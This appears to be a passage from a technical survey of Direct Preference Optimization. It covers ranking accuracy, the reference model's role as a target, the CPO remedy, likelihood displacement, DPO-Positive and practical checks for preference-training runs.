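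One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds per model. It then sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. In a five-epoch Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

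The reference model's log-odds largely determined which pairs ended up correct. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. This fits the threshold formula, because the log-odds between two long responses can easily reach tens of nats.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings. The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. Their ideal assumes unlimited optimization, whereas a run that stops at the lowest validation loss may have moved most pairs by only a few nats. For pairs on which all annotators agree, the optimal ratio is infinite, so calculating the ideal requires choosing a number slightly below 1 to replace the share of 1.

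### Whether raw ranking is the right test

DPO's objective rewards a change relative to the reference model, so training can succeed even when ranking accuracy is low. Wills and colleagues therefore measure accuracy by that change. They note that both responses may still have lost probability, and that high accuracy on this measure does not show that the model generates better text.

Chen and colleagues answer this in advance. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy, not from the ratio of the policy to the reference model. This is convincing for short answers, since if a model must answer "Yes" or "No", the ranking of the two largely determines what users see. The ranking matters less for long responses, because the policy will almost never produce either one word for word. A response with a log-probability of −62 appears about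 once in 10²⁷ samples. For long responses, training should make good responses in general more likely, and the ranking of two particular texts is weak evidence that it has, because the ranking also depends on their length and wording. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality either.

### The reference ranking as a target

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the problem a geometric form. Since the margin is β times the policy's log-odds minus the reference model's, they treat the reference model's log-odds as a target for the policy. They show that, as β grows, the loss divided by β approaches a hinge:

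$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\to\; \max\big(0,\; \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \delta_\theta\big)$$

Here δ is a model's log-odds for the chosen response. In the second pair, the policy's δ is −8, which is above the target of −20, so the hinge is zero even though the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

At ordinary values of β, the logistic loss still produces a gradient past the target. The second pair has a gradient weight of 0.231 now and would have 0.119 when its ranking flips, so training slows but doesn't stop. A pair with reference log-odds of −100 would have a weight of only 0.00005 when its ranking flips, and would be very unlikely to reach that point unless training on other pairs also raised its margin.

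Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy ranks every chosen response first. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, they find that 45.5% of pairs violate this condition. This is nearly the same as the share of pairs the reference model ranks wrongly, because in their data the reward difference adds only 0.20 nats on average to the reference model's log-odds, which have a standard deviation of 46.7.

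The 0.20 nats correspond to a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would then prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably not on that scale. If 80% of annotators preferred the chosen response in every pair, the optimal policy would move by 13.9 nats, and the share of violations would fall to roughly 34%, assuming normally distributed log-odds.

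The claim that the DPO and RLHF objectives differ goes too far. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model is valid whichever response that policy prefers. To prove that the objectives differ, they take a violating pair, raise the policy's log-odds above the RLHF optimum, and observe that the DPO loss falls. But they use only records that favor the chosen response. This argument doesn't depend on the violation, so it would imply the same difference for any other pair. If the data contain both orders in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's optimum is the RLHF optimum for violating pairs too. Both methods can therefore end with the rejected response ranked first, because both penalize leaving the reference model.

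### Testing the proposed remedy

The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts an extra term from the margin before applying the logistic loss:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The term is meant to require a larger margin for pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. For the second pair, with the paper's γ of 0.25, it equals 0.25 × (e⁶⁰ + e⁴⁰), or about 3 × 10²⁵, and the loss would be just as large. The gradient weight would be 1 for practically every pair at every step, so the adaptive margin would turn DPO into the unweighted objective, whose gradient doesn't shrink as the preference margin grows. The published algorithm uses these probabilities unchanged, so the reported results must come either from training with this constant weight or from code that differs from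 the formula.

The theory does not cover the chosen setting either. CPO replaces the optimal policy's probabilities in this term with the reference model's. The bound on the resulting error requires γ to be at most β/(2e) times the lowest reference probability. Even if that probability were 1, γ = 0.25 would require a β of at least 1.36.

Yang and colleagues also analyze a simplified version with a constant margin, which raises the target by 2γ/β, or 5 nats at β = 0.1. The second pair's target would rise from −20 to −15 and remain negative.

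In experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. The 90% confidence intervals of CPO and DPO do not overlap, but those of CPO and SimPO do. On AlpacaEval 2, the scores corrected for length were 26.6% for CPO, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO.

The differences were larger with a deliberately bad reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran each method on the rest. Length-corrected win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. DPO clearly performs worse from a poor starting point, and some part of CPO helps in that case.

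That something is probably not the removal of negative targets. In another test, Yang and colleagues set every negative reference log-odds to zero and left the DPO loss otherwise unchanged. This removes all negative targets, yet the model's win rate was 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. A second method in the paper, E-CPOC, uses a smoothed, adjustable version of this correction and guarantees that the optimal policy ranks every training pair correctly. The paper reports no experiments with E-CPOC, and its sharpest version with a required margin of zero is identical to the clipped baseline that scored 23.9%.

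### When the chosen response loses probability

The second example pair also shows a common pattern in the logs, in which the chosen log-probability falls while the margin grows. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. For a whole dataset, the paper defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. The lost probability must go to other responses. The displacement is called benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

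Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples or tokens, or the preceding fine-tuning stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They averaged the results over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
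| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

The second number in each row is the lowest value during training. In the first row, the displacement is benign because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of it moved to the opposite answer. The effect also appeared without the preceding fine-tuning stage and with the IPO loss.

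This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. As a simplified case, suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, with values of 2 for the chosen token "No", 3 for the rejected token "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The direction is then 2 − 3 = −1, and a step of that size changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

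For longer responses, Razin and colleagues find that similarity between the hidden embeddings of the two responses also matters. They measure it with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the token positions in the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. The score has the same form as the condition under which a single gradient step lowers the chosen log-probability, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The higher the score, the more likely the chosen response is to lose probability. On UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the CHES score identified the training pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures based on embeddings or shared tokens did not.

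In the paper's most worrying experiment, DPO training meant to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate fell because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding to the loss a fine-tuning term for the preferred response.

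### Changing the loss to hold the chosen response up

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability directly. It subtracts λ times the amount by which the chosen log-probability has dropped below the reference model's, if it has dropped at all, from the log-ratio difference:

$$m_{+} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\, \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

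Under ordinary DPO, both example pairs have a loss of 0.263. The modified loss is the same for the first pair, because its chosen response has gained probability. In the second pair, the chosen response has lost 2 nats of log-probability. With λ = 5, the expression in brackets therefore falls from 12 to 2, the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.598.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared its own method, MixDPO, with DPO-Positive and with DPO plus a fine-tuning term. MixDPO keeps difficult pairs in the data and trains on them as part of a curriculum. It scored higher than both alternatives after training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The paper argues against the usual practice of filtering out pairs that are difficult or cause displacement. Its results suggest that discarding such pairs can waste useful information, but they don't contradict the refusal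 experiment, which compared filtering with a different remedy on different data.

Other recent work examines why the standard objective allows displacement, where the chosen response loses probability. *C2-DPO* shows that the DPO loss also follows from a problem that applies the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Under the optimal policy for that problem, both responses tend to lose probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other penalties, each defined by a function f of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability. To resist displacement, f must not have its minimum at a ratio below 1. The usual function for the KL divergence, t log t, fails this condition because its minimum is at about 0.37. SquaredPO, a new loss that meets the condition, reduced displacement and matched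 DPO on standard benchmarks. The condition is necessary but not proven sufficient, and the theory describes optimal policies rather than the course of training.

The curves can be misleading early in training. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell, with a marked decline after step 1,000. The rejected reward fell as well. A short trial run could have missed these declines. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data, so a developer can look for it in held-out log-probabilities.

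A small decline is not necessarily a problem. If the chosen response in the second pair has 50 tokens, a drop of 2 nats in its log-probability lowers the probability of each token by about 4% on average. The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable, because displaced probability is then likely to end up on wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. It also notes that studies agree in attributing the problem to similar response pairs but measure similarity in different ways.

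### What else to measure

Several more checks need only the four log-probabilities already computed. Plotting the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately distinguishes the first example pair from the second. A histogram of margins shows the confident errors that an average hides. The policy's own log-odds show how many pairs it still ranks wrongly, and this count matters most when the responses are short.

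None of these checks shows where displaced probability has gone, so a developer has to sample responses from the policy to find out. The average of log π_θ − log π_ref over those samples estimates the KL divergence, and reading some of them can reveal repetition, evasive answers or a change in length. Sampling also reveals whether someone has swapped the chosen and rejected columns throughout the dataset. The curves don't reveal this mistake, because the loss can fall and reward accuracy can rise on both training and held-out data while the policy learns the opposite of what the annotators wanted.

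Some of the tests should target the abilities most at risk. Tests for a run intended to improve safety should count refusals on unsafe requests, and tests for a run that includes mathematics should use problems with checkable answers. The starting model should take the same tests, since a refusal rate of 33% is alarming only if the starting model's rate was higher, such as 74%.

To assess general quality, people or a strong language model can compare the policy's responses with the starting model's on the same prompts, with each pair shown in random order and response lengths recorded. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints are unreliable.

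Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses to training prompts. At first, both measures rose together. As the policy's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, but the win rate fell. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test loss would therefore have selected a model with a lower win rate than an earlier one.
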